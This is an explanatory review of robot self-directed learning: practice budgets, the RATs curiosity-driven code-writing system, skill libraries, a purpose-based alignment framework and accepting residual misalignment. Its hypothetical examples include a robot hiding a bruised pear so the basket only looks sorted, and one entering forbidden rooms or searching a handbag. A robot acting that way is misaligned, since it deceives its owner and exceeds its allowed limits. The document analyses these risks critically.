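Vats and colleagues prove that their allocation is optimal, but only if the predictions are right. They acknowledge that optimistic initial guesses could lead the robot to start on a plan it can't finish. The method also needs a description of each skill, a reward for practising it, and a reward for each finished task. The kitchen robot may know how many hours it has on its free Sunday, but nobody has told it how much making oatmeal is worth compared with making toast.

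### Sixty attempts in minutes and interruptions

A budget measured in attempts also doesn't account for how long each attempt takes. In Telrandhe and Sharma's first session, the quickest success took 18 seconds and the slowest failures took 48. Sixty attempts could therefore take from 18 to 48 minutes, not counting the time between them.

The next table estimates the resources needed for the 60 attempts that Vats and colleagues allowed for oatmeal, using averages from Telrandhe and Sharma's logs. The robots and tasks differ, so the example shows how to do the calculation and does not predict what a robot would need to learn to use a microwave.

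| For 60 attempts | Keep retrying | Call a person after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 47 | 39 |
| Robot time | 39 min | 38 min |
| Part spent on failed attempts | 8 min | 10 min |
| Part spent returning home and checking the result | 10 min | 10 min |
| Human interventions | 6 | 11 |
| Human time | 2 min | 7 min |

Both columns cover the same number of attempts and almost the same robot time. On average, a success takes 50 seconds of robot time and 2.3 seconds of human time with retrying, compared with 57 and 10.4 seconds with the retry limit. If the owner values one second of their own time as much as ten seconds of the robot's, a success takes the equivalent of 50 + 23 = 73 seconds of robot time with retrying and 57 + 104 = 161 seconds with the limit.

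Much of that gap comes from one accident unrelated to the retry limit. The repair took 130 seconds, about 60% of all the human time recorded with the limit. A few more sessions could change the comparison considerably.

When nobody is home, practice stops the first time the robot can't continue without help, so it hardly matters how much trouble an intervention would be. With simple retrying, a person stepped in five times in 47 attempts, or about once every six minutes of robot time, counting any set-up at the start of a session. At that rate, the kitchen robot would probably get through only a small part of its 60 attempts before it had to wait for its owner.

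## A code-writing robot system that plays before it is instructed

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), a system that practises in simulation before anyone assigns it a task. Its agents, programs that each use a language model for one job, invent practice tasks, write code to control the robot, check the results and decide what to keep. The system saves whatever works as ordinary program code, which it can later use on a physical robot. Practising in simulation doesn't wear out motors or require anyone to pick up fallen objects.

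### Skills stored as code

The robots described so far stored their skills in network weights or recorded movements. In an approach called *code as policy*, a language model instead writes a short program for each task. The program controls the robot by calling *primitives*, which are functions supplied by engineers. In one of its two simulators, RATs started with 13 primitives, including functions that find an object by name, plan a grasp, move the gripper to a given pose, and open or close it. REAL-X started with far less, at most a ready-made push.

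A *skill library* keeps useful pieces of these programs for later tasks. The best-known forerunner is Voyager, a language-model agent that plays *Minecraft*. It adds a program to its library once the program passes the agent's own check. When it gets a new task, it searches the library for similar entries. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, credits Voyager with setting the pattern for robot systems, which differ mainly in what they store and what they require of a new entry. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a different agent given Voyager's library solved tasks it could not solve without the library.

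Zhang and colleagues argue that most code-writing robots learn only after a person gives them an instruction, although Voyager already chose its own tasks. RATs fills its library before it receives instructions, in an intrinsic phase of 50 practice rounds.

### One round of play

Each round begins with the *proposer*, a language model that receives a description of the scene, a summary of the library and the outcomes of recent tasks. It suggests several tasks, and a formula picks one. In LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated household tasks, another agent then builds a scene for the chosen task. If the task is to put the butter on the plate, the agent places both on a table. In MolmoSpaces, the second simulator, the robot is in a furnished house, and the scene description includes only objects that are visible and within reach.

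A planner divides the task into steps, and a second agent checks the plan against the camera image for errors, such as a first step that opens a drawer that is already open. Another agent writes the Python code. Before the robot moves, a checker rejects code with syntax errors, calls to unavailable functions or endless loops.

After each attempt, one verifier decides whether the task succeeded and another examines the individual steps. For example, if the robot grasped the butter but dropped it beside the plate, the next attempt can keep the grasp and change only the placement. A diagnosis agent suggests a specific correction, such as gripping two centimetres lower. The robot gets up to five attempts. If one movement keeps failing, the system can practise it separately.

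*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supports the emphasis on individual steps. The study varied the feedback that a coding agent received on five simulated tasks. The agent's programs succeeded 25% of the time with feedback on whole episodes, 36% with feedback on every motion, and 52% with feedback on each meaningful step. In a wrench-hanging task, the agent with whole-episode feedback kept rewriting the final reach, although the error was an earlier misjudgement of where the wrench's ring was. But more detail isn't always better, since whole-episode feedback worked best for packing syringes.

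In LIBERO-PRO, RATs also has information that a robot in a kitchen would lack, because the simulator reports which goal conditions are satisfied. Without these reports, the system has to judge success from images, and Zhang and colleagues list its heavy reliance on this kind of visual checking as a limitation.

### How it chooses a task

The formula multiplies the count-based novelty bonus described earlier by a term that is highest for tasks of intermediate difficulty:

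$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}} \times 4r(1-r)$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the robot has tried this combination of object and skill, and $r$ is the estimated success rate of the skills that the task requires. (If a task involves several combinations, the first term is their average. The full version also adds a bonus for retrying some failed tasks and subtracts a penalty for tasks that closely resemble recent failures.)

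An untried combination with $r = 0.5$ scores 1 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0, the maximum. After three attempts, the first factor falls to $1/\sqrt{4}$, so the score drops to 0.5 if $r$ has not changed. An untried combination with $r = 0.9$ scores 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, because the robot can probably do it already.

Unlike learning progress, this formula doesn't measure whether the robot is improving. If a task succeeds half the time by luck, its difficulty term stays at 1, and only the novelty term eventually makes the robot switch to other tasks.

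RATs estimates $r$ as the lower end of a confidence interval, so that one lucky success doesn't count as mastery. For example, its function for grasping an object from above and lifting it had worked in 5 of 12 uses. The plain success rate is 0.42, but the lower end of the interval is 0.19. Using the lower figure reduces the difficulty term from 0.97 to 0.62.

Zhang and colleagues publish the scores from the fifteenth round in MolmoSpaces, in which the proposer suggested five tasks. The system rejected one because the simulator did not support it. The other four were new combinations, so their scores differed only in $r$.

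| Proposed task | Estimated success rate $r$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the tissue box | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Push the drawer closed | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pull the drawer further open | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Put the cloth in the drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The robot failed all four times it tried to lift the tissue box, which led the system to write a new function for centring a grasp.

The 0.90 for pulling the drawer open looks much too high. Zhang and colleagues explain that the estimates for the two drawer tasks were based partly on the primitives for opening and closing the *gripper*, which have little to do with drawers. In the later tests, the robot completed only 20% of the opening tasks. With $r = 0.2$, pulling the drawer would have scored 0.64 and ranked above the tissue box. The formula is sensible, but its results depend on the system correctly matching each task to the skills it needs.

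### What the robot keeps

After a program succeeds, an agent extracts at most two functions from it and replaces specific names with parameters, so that code for picking up a bowl can pick up other things. The system labels each new function "experimental" and changes the label to "verified" if, after at least three uses, at least half have succeeded. It hides the function from future plans if, after at least ten uses, at most a fifth have succeeded.

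The system stores failures in a separate memory as short lessons that describe a situation, a mistake and a correction. Every five rounds, a curator merges duplicates, and another agent can write new functions to deal with repeated failures. During the 50 rounds in MolmoSpaces, the library grew to 27 functions and the memory to 121 lessons. Some functions proved useful beyond the task they came from. In round 25, the robot learned to slide a black shoe towards itself, and in round 30 it used the resulting function to slide a Bluetooth speaker.

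A function labeled "verified" can still fail often. By round 15, one verified function for planning grasps had succeeded in only 4 of 16 uses. The system eventually hid it, after it had succeeded in 6 of 26 uses.

### How much of the improvement comes from play

The library stops changing before the extrinsic phase. Zhang and colleagues compared RATs with CaP-Agent0, an existing code-writing agent that had only the primitives. On 60 LIBERO-PRO tasks, with ten trials each, RATs succeeded 43.8% of the time and CaP-Agent0 23.2%. The best of three *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn images and instructions directly into movements, succeeded 12.8% of the time.

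This gain of 20.6 percentage points combines the effects of RATs' library from play and its more elaborate way of carrying out tasks, which uses a planner, verifiers and retries during the tests. A further experiment separated the two effects by giving each library to both executors, the systems that write and run the code for an assigned task. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Practice before the test | CaP-Agent0 as executor | Full RATs executor |
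|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 36.3 |
| 50 random tasks | 24.7 | 38.3 |
| 50 tasks chosen by RATs | 32.3 | 44.3 |

(The last figure is 44.3 instead of 43.8 because the experiment used five trials per task with the full executor.)

Play adds 9.1 points with the simple executor and 8.0 with the full one. The better executor adds 13.1 points without any play. Play therefore accounts for about 8 to 9 points, or roughly two fifths, of the 20.6-point headline gain.

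The 9.1-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about 3.5 standard errors if every trial is independent. The 8.0-point difference with the full executor is about 2.0 standard errors. However, trials on the same task are not independent. Zhang and colleagues also don't report repeating the 50 rounds of play to see how much libraries vary, so a second library might do noticeably better or worse.

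The choice of practice tasks matters too. Practicing random tasks for the same number of rounds added only 1.5 to 2 points, so having a library isn't enough on its own.

The two executors also gained most from play on different kinds of tests. With CaP-Agent0, almost three quarters of the gain came from tests that varied the objects. The full executor already did well on those tests without play, and most of its gain came from tests that varied the goal. Apparently, a better executor can work out during a task some of what the robot learned in play.

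### When learned skills get in the way

In MolmoSpaces, RATs raised the average success rate from 21.0% to 38.0% on 40 tasks with ten trials each. Here too, play accounted for the smaller part of the gain.

| Task | CaP-Agent0, no play | CaP-Agent0, play | Full executor, no play | Full executor, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 14 | 17 | 11 | 20 |
| Closing | 36 | 62 | 65 | 73 |
| Picking up | 23 | 14 | 45 | 37 |
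| Picking and placing | 11 | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| Average | 21.0 | 25.8 | 32.8 | 38.0 |

Play accounted for about 5 of the 17 points with either executor. Each gain is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the evidence is weaker than in LIBERO-PRO. The clearest benefit was in closing things, and the robot had successfully practised pushing drawers shut during play.

The robot's performance at picking things up fell with both executors. Either drop could be due to chance, but a drop in both is surprising because lifting was one of the robot's two most common practice tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly matched skill can hurt performance and say the system needs better ways to choose skills.

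Their usage records suggest this could happen through a flaw in one popular function, which could affect most of the trials. The robot called a learned function in 391 of the 400 trials, but it used only 14 of its 27 functions, and only four of those were for picking things up. Over half of all calls were to functions that locate objects, so much of what the robot reused was perception rather than movement.

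### A different simulator and a physical robot

Code that refers to objects by name should be easier to move to another robot than a network trained on one set of joints. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving the LIBERO-PRO library to CaP-Agent0 in a third simulator, RoboSuite, where RATs had never played. Average success over seven tasks rose from 40.3% to 49.1%.

The largest gain was in lifting an object with two arms, where successes rose from 5 to 17 in 50 trials, even though the robot had practised with only one arm. In the example Zhang and colleagues analyse, the new program follows the structure of the learned functions without calling any of them, so the library seems to have served as a set of worked examples. In another two-armed task, handing an object from one gripper to the other, successes fell from 12 to 10 in 50 trials, a drop well within chance. The library made no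 difference to fitting a nut, which always failed, or to wiping up a spill, which always succeeded.

A physical arm then used the same library without any practice on the hardware. Its two tasks were to pick up a red cube and to put a cube in a bowl. It succeeded in 24 of 80 trials (30.0%) without the library and 31 of 80 (38.8%) with it.

To check whether this difference exceeds chance, suppose that the library had no effect. The best estimate of the common success rate is then 55 out of 160, or 0.344, and the standard error of the difference is

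$$\sqrt{0.344 \times 0.656 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{80} + \tfrac{1}{80}\right)} \approx 0.075$$

The difference of 0.0875 is only 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four, so this test doesn't show that the library helped. A gap of this size would reach two standard errors only with roughly 240 trials per version.

A second physical test is much more convincing. With the library from MolmoSpaces, the robot swapped two cubes in 7 of 30 trials and closed a drawer in 8 of 30. Without it, the robot closed the drawer twice and never swapped the cubes. A difference as large as 15 successes against 2, each in 60 trials, would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. So the library probably transferred to hardware, but the robot still failed in three quarters of the trials with it.

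Zhang and colleagues say that they evaluated the system mainly in simulation, and that the robot can practise only with the objects and physics its simulators provide.

### The cost of play in tokens

Simulated play doesn't wear out a robot's motors, but it does use a language model, and providers measure that use in *tokens*, or word fragments. The 50 rounds took about 30 million tokens. In a breakdown of ten rounds, diagnosing failures used the largest share of the tokens, 40.5%, while writing code used 28.8% and proposing tasks used only 1.9%.

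CaP-Agent0 could have used those tokens on the assigned tasks instead. Spread over the 60 tasks in LIBERO-PRO, the 30 million tokens would add 0.5 million per task to the 1.6 million that CaP-Agent0 normally used. To test this, Zhang and colleagues raised its limit from 10 turns of writing and revising code to 15. Its success rate rose from 23.2% to 26.0%, still well below the 32.3% it reached with 10 turns and the library. For this number of tasks, the tokens were better used on practice beforehand than on extra turns.

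The result depends on how many tasks people assign. If an owner assigned only ten, play would take 3 million tokens per task, almost twice what CaP-Agent0 normally uses for one. The comparison also leaves out the full executor, whose planners and verifiers use more tokens during the tests.

Besides taking extra turns, another alternative to play is starting the task over. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared robot agents' results from one long session with their best result from three fresh, shorter attempts. On the hardest of its five groups of simulated tasks, two models did slightly better with fresh attempts, while three did worse by 5 to 24 points. Fresh attempts helped the models that usually reached their first success early. CaP-Agent0 might have made better use of its additional tokens by starting over, although nobody has tested this.

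### Other code-writing robots in 2026

The closest counterpart to RATs is also in *SEAR*, in a condition called "self-exploration". An agent enters a scene without an instruction or a judge, proposes its own tasks and practises them. It sees the instruction only after practising, and then writes a final program. Wang and colleagues report that general routines for grasping and control carried over to new tasks and simulators, but solutions to particular tasks did not. On a physical robot, the agent succeeded more often during practice than on new scenes arranged by people.

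Most of the experiments with libraries used assigned tasks. In these, a library helped most when the model already succeeded 30% to 80% of the time without one, adding 12.0 points on average. It added 3.0 points below that range and 0.9 above it. By this pattern, CaP-Agent0 would be a little too weak to benefit much, but it gained 9.1 points in LIBERO-PRO.

A library's quality also matters. On the hardest group of tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without a library, 42.4% with the one it had built itself, and 60.6% with another model's. Wang and colleagues found that mistaken beliefs stored in a library carry over to later tasks.

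Several similar systems explore only after they have an instruction. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), the agent receives its task and then solves exploratory subtasks to fill gaps in its knowledge. The robots in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) also begin by reading the task. Waiting for a task keeps the robot from practising things nobody needs, but it also means the robot can't use the time before the task arrives to learn.

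### Does play on request count as intrinsic motivation?

The proposer's prompt describes it as driven by curiosity and instructs it to act like a child of three or four who sees an object, reaches for it and does one simple thing. One could object that a robot prompted to play is simply following an instruction.

*Is this machine playing?* describes agents, called Eko, that controlled a body on a simulated island for 30 hours. Their prompts included instructions to begin and to keep going, but no request to play or propose tasks. The paper contrasts this with Voyager, which is prompted to produce a curriculum. But the main Eko agents also had a file that described them as naturally curious and easily bored, which was a less direct form of the same request. The agents stacked blocks, staged games of bowling and ran experiments on the island's physics. Afterwards, they placed an average of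 10.3 objects on the island's highest point in an hour, compared with 3.5 for agents that had never been on the island.

A written request to be curious arguably should not disqualify a system from counting as intrinsically motivated, because a designer who rewards ensemble disagreement makes the same choice in mathematical form. The scoring formula in RATs still fits the definition of an intrinsic motivation because $n$ and $r$ come from the robot's own record of attempts, so a robot with a different history would get different scores for the same list of tasks.

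The proposer takes the robot's successes and failures into account, but its list also reflects people's ideas of what is worth doing, as with SENSEI. In LIBERO-PRO, the prompt even names the objects that the ready-made grasping function handled reliably in benchmark tests.

RATs beat random practice by 6 to 8 points, but the experiments can't show whether the proposer or the curiosity formula matters more, because random practice lacked both. Zhang and colleagues could find out by keeping the proposer and picking one of its suggestions at random. If the results stayed the same, the benefit would come from the language model proposing sensible tasks, and the formula would add very little.

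The answer would matter most for unexpected discoveries. Six of the 13 main Eko agents found that a block thrown in the middle of a jump flies much higher, which the island's designers had not known. A proposer restricted to simple, single-step tasks with reliable objects leaves fewer chances for such surprises. RATs is also limited to discovering movements that its primitives can express, which Zhang and colleagues expect to matter most for tasks that need dexterity.

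## The purpose framework for self-chosen goals

Baldassarre and colleagues propose a framework in which the robot has an internal version of what its owner and its designer want, and uses it to decide what to explore before anyone assigns a task. The language models that help SENSEI and RATs choose what to practise, by contrast, have no information about the particular person who will use the robot.

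### How free exploration drifts away from the owner

Their reason is that the robot's time is limited, there is no obvious limit to what it could learn in real homes and workplaces, and intrinsic motivations don't depend on what the owner needs. The robot will therefore learn only a small part of what it could, and probably not the part its owner needs.

An invented example shows how much depends on the second premise. Suppose a kitchen offers 1,000 things to learn, the robot has time for 50, and its owner will ask for 10. If the robot's choices are unrelated to the owner's, it will learn on average 50 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.5 of the 10. In a laboratory scene with only 60 things to learn, the same robot would learn about 8.3 of the 10.

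Nearly all of the 50 skills are useless to this owner, and on average 9.5 of the 10 skills the owner needs are missing. These two problems usually occur together, but a robot with unlimited time would have only the first. It would learn all 1,000 skills, including the owner's ten, and the only drawback of the other 990 would be the practice spent on them.

The remaining danger is that the robot explores in unacceptable ways. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 things involve searching a personal bag, breaking something fragile or entering a forbidden room. A robot with time for 50 does one of these on average, and a robot with time for everything does all 20. More practice time therefore solves the problem of missing skills but increases unacceptable exploration.

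Earlier experiments support the claim that robots drift, even in small worlds. LEXA's explorer spent its time in a real play kitchen studying its own arm, and CEE-US flicked blocks more than it stacked them. The invented numbers exaggerate the problem, though, because they were chosen as if every skill were unrelated to the others. The data Plan2Explore gathered without a task prepared a simulated body for four tasks, so a robot can be ready for a request it never practised. This overlap makes missing skills less common, but it doesn't protect the bag.

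Focusing on the owner's wishes can also backfire. Forestier's torso robot almost never moved the ball when it practised only with the ball, because it never learned to use the joystick.

### From a wish to a state of the kitchen

A *purpose* is what people want a robot to learn, do or avoid, stated independently of any particular environment. The main example is having fruit sorted into different containers. In one kitchen, that might mean bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another, apples in a pot and pears on a plate. These are different *goals* that satisfy the same purpose.

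The robot's own version of a purpose is called a *need* if the designer built it in and a *mission* if the robot learned it. For example, keeping the battery charged is a need, and sorting fruit for a particular owner is a mission. Some needs are just reflexes, such as swerving around an obstacle. Others come with a *utility function*, which assigns each situation a number for how desirable it is, with negative numbers for situations to avoid.

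Curiosity stays in the framework as one need among others. Its utility can be how much the robot expects an experience to reduce the uncertainty of its world model. The designer can also build in a need to approach people and find out what they want, which is how the robot acquires its missions.

Baldassarre and colleagues define alignment by states of the world. Leaving out some of their indices, the condition is

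$$\{\, s : f_h(s) \in P_h \,\} = \{\, s : f_c(s) \in P_c \,\}$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the kitchen. The function $f_h$ represents how the human sees that state and describes it to herself, and $P_h$ is the set of descriptions that satisfy her purpose. $f_c$ and $P_c$ are the robot's equivalents. The robot is aligned if it and the human would accept exactly the same states, even if they think about fruit differently.

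Suppose the owner sorts fruit by kind and the robot has learned to sort it by colour.

| Kitchen | Arrangement | Owner's verdict | Robot's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red apples in the bowl, green pears on the plate | Sorted | Sorted |
| Second | Red and green apples in the bowl, green pears on the plate | Sorted | Not sorted |
| Second | Red apples in the bowl, green apples and green pears on the plate | Not sorted | Sorted |

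In the first kitchen, colour and kind always correspond, so the robot is fully aligned there. In the second, they don't, and the robot takes apart arrangements that its owner likes. A robot can therefore pass every test where it learned its mission and still fail as soon as the apples are a different colour.

The definition also depends on what the owner can see. If the robot hides a bruised pear at the bottom of the basket and the owner never looks underneath, the basket looks sorted. This state therefore satisfies the left side of the equation, and the two sides can match perfectly.

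End states also don't describe how the robot reached them. A robot that cuts through a forbidden bedroom on its way to the fruit bowl leaves the kitchen in the same state as one that goes around. The framework can handle this with a purpose that gives being in the bedroom a negative utility, but then the robot has to evaluate every state it passes through, even while exploring. It must also recognise in advance what it should avoid, because learning from experience that vases are fragile means breaking one.

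### Getting from the purpose to a skill

The framework divides the work into four sub-problems. The robot has to acquire the right purpose (alignment), work out what it means in a particular setting, such as a kitchen (grounding), and learn to achieve it (competence). Once it has several purposes, it also has to choose between those that compete (arbitration).

There are three ways to align the robot's purpose with a person's. The designer can build it in, which suits wishes that apply everywhere, such as not hurting people, if the designer can express them correctly. The owner can state the purpose in words. Words can express almost any purpose, but the owner and the robot may understand them differently. For example, a tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to most cooks. Baldassarre and colleagues expect that resolving such ambiguities may take a lot of feedback.

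The robot can also infer the purpose from examples. The owner can show it several sorted kitchens, or the robot can arrange the fruit itself and ask for approval. If every example has bananas in a basket, the robot can't tell whether the rule is "one kind of fruit per container" or "bananas belong in baskets". It needs a case where the two rules give different answers, such as a bowl holding only bananas, and someone available to judge it.

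Grounding turns the purpose into goals that fit the robot's surroundings. The robot picks out the objects in its camera image, decides which are fruit and which are containers, and generates arrangements that would count as sorted. With three kinds of fruit and three containers, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to give each kind its own container.

To gain competence, the robot practises these arrangements. It can give itself a reward of 1 when it reaches an arrangement and 0 otherwise, but a beginner would then get 0 almost every time. A learned estimate of how much utility is likely to follow from each situation gives it a signal to learn from before its first success. The framework determines which goals are worth practising, and the robot still needs goal babbling, world models and other methods of self-directed practice to learn how to reach them.

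The framework also partly answers the joystick problem. A robot may generate its own missions to serve an existing one, and Baldassarre and colleagues give the example of learning to open doors in order to get around the house. But a robot can set itself the mission of mastering the joystick only after it has found that the joystick is related to the ball. The robot therefore probably needs some undirected curiosity, even if its owner wants only one thing.

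### One acceptable state or all of them

An owner who wants the fruit sorted is usually happy with any of the six arrangements. A different owner might want the robot to be ready for whichever arrangement she names on Monday. The paper treats these as two separate learning problems. For a finite set $G$ of acceptable states, the robot should maximise one of these two quantities:

$$\max_{g \in G} R(g) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} R(g)$$

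$R(g)$ is the robot's competence at reaching state $g$, for example its success rate. The expression on the left is its competence at its best state, and the one on the right is its average over all of them. (The paper uses integrals for the average, since positions on a table vary continuously.)

The table compares three imaginary robots on the six arrangements. The last column counts how many they reach at least 60% of the time.

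| Success rates | Best | Average | Reliable arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for one arrangement, 0.1 for the other five | 0.95 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 0.7 for all six | 0.70 | 0.70 | 6 |
| 1.0 for five, 0 for the sixth | 1.00 | 0.83 | 5 |

The robot with 0.95 for one arrangement is a good choice for the easygoing owner and nearly useless to the other. The average has a weakness too, because it favours the robot that never manages the sixth arrangement over the one that is decent at everything. Only the second robot meets the paper's formal condition that competence must exceed a threshold for *every* acceptable state. Baldassarre and colleagues soften that condition to "as many as possible", which fits the average better. A designer who can't tolerate complete failure on any arrangement would have to maximise worst-case competence instead.

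The average over all acceptable states is closely related to the objective Cartoni and colleagues defined for the free day, which weights each goal by the probability $\tau(g)$ that someone will ask for it. A purpose sets that probability to zero outside $G$ and makes it equal for all goals inside $G$. This gives the robot some information about $\tau(g)$, where it would otherwise have none.

In the invented kitchen, suppose a purpose narrows the 1,000 learnable things to 100 that include the owner's ten. With time to learn 50, the robot would learn five of the ten on average instead of 0.5. If it misunderstood the purpose and its 100 candidates included none of the ten, it would learn none of them. Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre have built a learning system that focuses in this way.

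### A robot that would rather visit than recharge

A robot with several purposes has to choose among them. Baldassarre and colleagues give each purpose $i$ a priority $\pi_i$, separate from its current utility $U_i$. The utility ranks situations within one purpose, for example a half-sorted bowl below a sorted one. The priority is how much the purpose matters compared with others. They advise changing priorities when circumstances change and leaving the utilities alone, so that a busy day doesn't change what the robot counts as a well-sorted bowl.

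If the robot can pursue two purposes at once, it adds up their utilities, each multiplied by its priority. If they are incompatible, it can choose at random with these probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta \pi_i U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \pi_j U_j}}$$

This rule is called a *softmax*. The paper calls $\beta$ a temperature parameter, and larger values make the robot favour the leading purpose more strongly.

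The paper illustrates arbitration with a story about a robot that has a mission to be near a smiling person during the day and a need to recharge its battery. At first the mission has a priority of 10 and the need has a priority of 2, so the robot keeps visiting the person and risks running out of power. At night, when the mission has no utility, the robot mostly recharges but also disturbs someone who is asleep. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives night-time visits a negative utility. After that, the robot visits by day, recharges when it needs to, and leaves people alone at night.

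The eight "trials" are hypothetical, so the only way to check the story is to put its numbers into the rule. The next table does this, assuming that $\beta$ is 1, that recharging has a utility of 0 when the battery is full and 1 when it is empty, and that a visit is worth 1 by day and −1 on the revised nights.

| Situation | Visit, priority × utility | Recharge, priority × utility | Chance of recharging |
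|---|---|---|---|
| Day, original settings, empty battery | 10 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 0.03% |
| Day, revised settings, empty battery | 5 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 4.7% |
| Day, revised settings, half-full battery | 5 × 1 | 2 × 0.5 | 1.8% |
| Night, original settings, empty battery | 10 × 0 | 2 × 1 | 88% |
| Night, revised settings, empty battery | 5 × (−1) | 2 × 1 | 99.9% |

(The paper's text puts the mission's original night-time priority at 10, and a figure caption puts it at 0. This makes no difference, because the utility is 0 either way.)

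At night, the robot behaves as described. Under the original settings, it approaches the sleeping person in 12% of its choices, and the negative utility nearly eliminates this. During the day, it does not behave as described. The revision makes recharging about 140 times more likely, but with an empty battery the robot still goes visiting more than 95% of the time. Adjusting $\beta$ can't fix this, because 5 × 1 is more than 2 × 1, so the robot recharges in less than half of its choices at every positive value of $\beta$. Unless the person happens to be standing next to the charger, choosing the option with the higher total utility doesn't help either, since a visit is worth 5 and a charge is worth 2.

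The robot would recharge reliably if the priority of energy rose as the battery ran down, which fits the paper's advice to adjust priorities. If the priority is 10 times the share of the battery used, the robot chooses recharging over a visit worth 5 in 7.6% of choices at half charge, 80% at 20% charge and 96% at 10% charge. The robot would also have to stick to its choice. If it chose again at five points on the way to the charger, with an 80% chance of choosing to recharge each time, it would complete the trip only about a third of the time.

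Distance adds another difficulty because, in the story, recharging has utility only when the robot is touching a charger. A robot across the room with a low battery has no incentive to go to the charger until it has learned to anticipate the benefit, and it must set off while it still has enough power to get there.

A strict hierarchy avoids most of this. The paper mentions one as an alternative, with safety ahead of missions. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023), a survey, describes a similar hierarchy in which a robot meets basic needs, such as safety and energy, before it cooperates with others. A rule that sends the robot to the charger whenever its battery drops below 20% applies no matter how much people enjoy its visits. But the limits must be chosen carefully. If only a full battery satisfied the need, the robot would turn back to the charger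 as soon as it left. Romero, Bellas and Duro, in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, had already treated the balance between a robot's drives as something to engineer, and the battery story suggests that this is harder than setting two numbers.

The framework leaves the arbitration rule open, so none of this refutes it. But it shows that a set of priorities can look plausible on paper and still produce the wrong behaviour. The user in the story noticed the problem because the robot visibly neglected its battery. If the priorities had instead sent the robot into a handbag once a month, the problem would have been much harder to notice.

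### Accepting that some misalignment will remain

Baldassarre and colleagues set aside the general problem of aligning AI with human values. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) address this problem for robots that learn open-endedly, and conclude that no method will solve it completely. Both papers come from the European project PILLAR-Robots and share two authors, so the newer one is better read as a continuation than as independent support.

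In arguing against full alignment, they consider two ways of achieving it. One is to build robots that are moral agents, able to tell right from wrong and choose accordingly. This may require something like artificial consciousness, which nobody knows how to build, and it is doubtful whether people should build it to use as a tool. A robot that chose its own values might also choose different ones from ours.

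The other way is to give the robot a set of values to follow. Someone then has to decide whose values count, since not everyone can take part in the decision. A short list leaves a lot to interpretation, and a long one contains conflicts. People's values also change over time, and it may be impossible to teach a machine all the background assumptions and exceptions that come with them.

van Lier and colleagues say that this makes full alignment impossible both in theory and in practice. The practical half is convincing. The theoretical half is less so, because the four difficulties show that alignment with a whole society's values is bound to be imperfect, which doesn't rule out full alignment on something narrow. In a kitchen with red apples and green pears, even the robot that sorted by colour accepted the same states as its owner. But no household consists only of fruit, and robots that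 keep learning will keep leaving the narrow cases behind. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, a post about a 2025 journal article, describes a similar "structural tension" between open-ended intelligence and robust alignment.

Their second point matters more for design. A robot that is very closely aligned overall may still do one thing that nobody would tolerate. People should therefore ask under what conditions they can accept the incidents that remain, rather than try to maximise alignment. They compare this to a playground, where children will fall however well someone builds it, so the builder limits the height of the fall and puts something soft underneath.

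The central concept is *residual risk*, the potential for harm that remains after people take the available precautions. The term comes from existing risk management, including guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the EU's AI Act, but neither fully defines when such a risk is acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues set three conditions.

The risk must be *limited*, which depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small risks add up. A robot that often spills water may be more acceptable than one that very rarely starts a fire.

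The risk must also be justified to the people who bear it. A cleaning robot might endanger only a few workers while everyone else benefits, but the small number at risk wouldn't make that fair. People may also put up with a technology because they lack information or alternatives, so their tolerance doesn't show that the risk is justified.

The judgement must also be *modifiable*, because the robot and its surroundings change and a judgement made last year may no longer hold. For example, playground equipment that was once safe now burns children in hotter summers.

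### From the workshop to the home in four stages

The proposed mechanisms apply from the robot's development through its use in the home. Developers first make the robot robust, test it, and match its appearance to its abilities. They should remove eyes that can't see, because these lead people to expect things the robot can't do. If a mismatch is unavoidable, developers should demonstrate it openly.

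A group of experts on the intended setting then lists what could go wrong there. The group can approve the robot, reject it, or ask for changes to the robot or its surroundings. For the kitchen robot, one change might simply be a hook for handbags outside its reach. Van Lier and colleagues add that people should reshape an environment for a robot only if the robot is the best option for the job.

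The next stage is a trial in an organisation such as a museum or a hospital, where several people can supervise the robot and gradually widen its range. Staff phase out useless or harmful learned behaviour. What remains becomes an *authorised envelope*, the range of behaviour that the robot is allowed to learn. The robot enters private homes only after this trial, and it may learn there only within the envelope. Rules modelled on those for pets would cover the remaining cases, with licences for unusual robots, a team that can remove dangerous ones, and insurance for victims.

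The comparison with animals is also part of the argument that the framework can work. A dog doesn't share its owner's values and no one can predict exactly what it will do, but people know roughly what dogs can and can't do and arrange their homes accordingly. A robot's body and surroundings similarly limit what it can do. For example, an arm bolted to a kitchen counter can't enter the bedroom, whatever behavior its curiosity signal rewards.

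Under this approach, the kitchen robot would arrive with an envelope from its trials and spend its free Sunday practising only inside it, rather than exploring a stranger's home from scratch. That would give the owner some protection before anyone has told the robot anything about the household.

### Difficulties with the proposal

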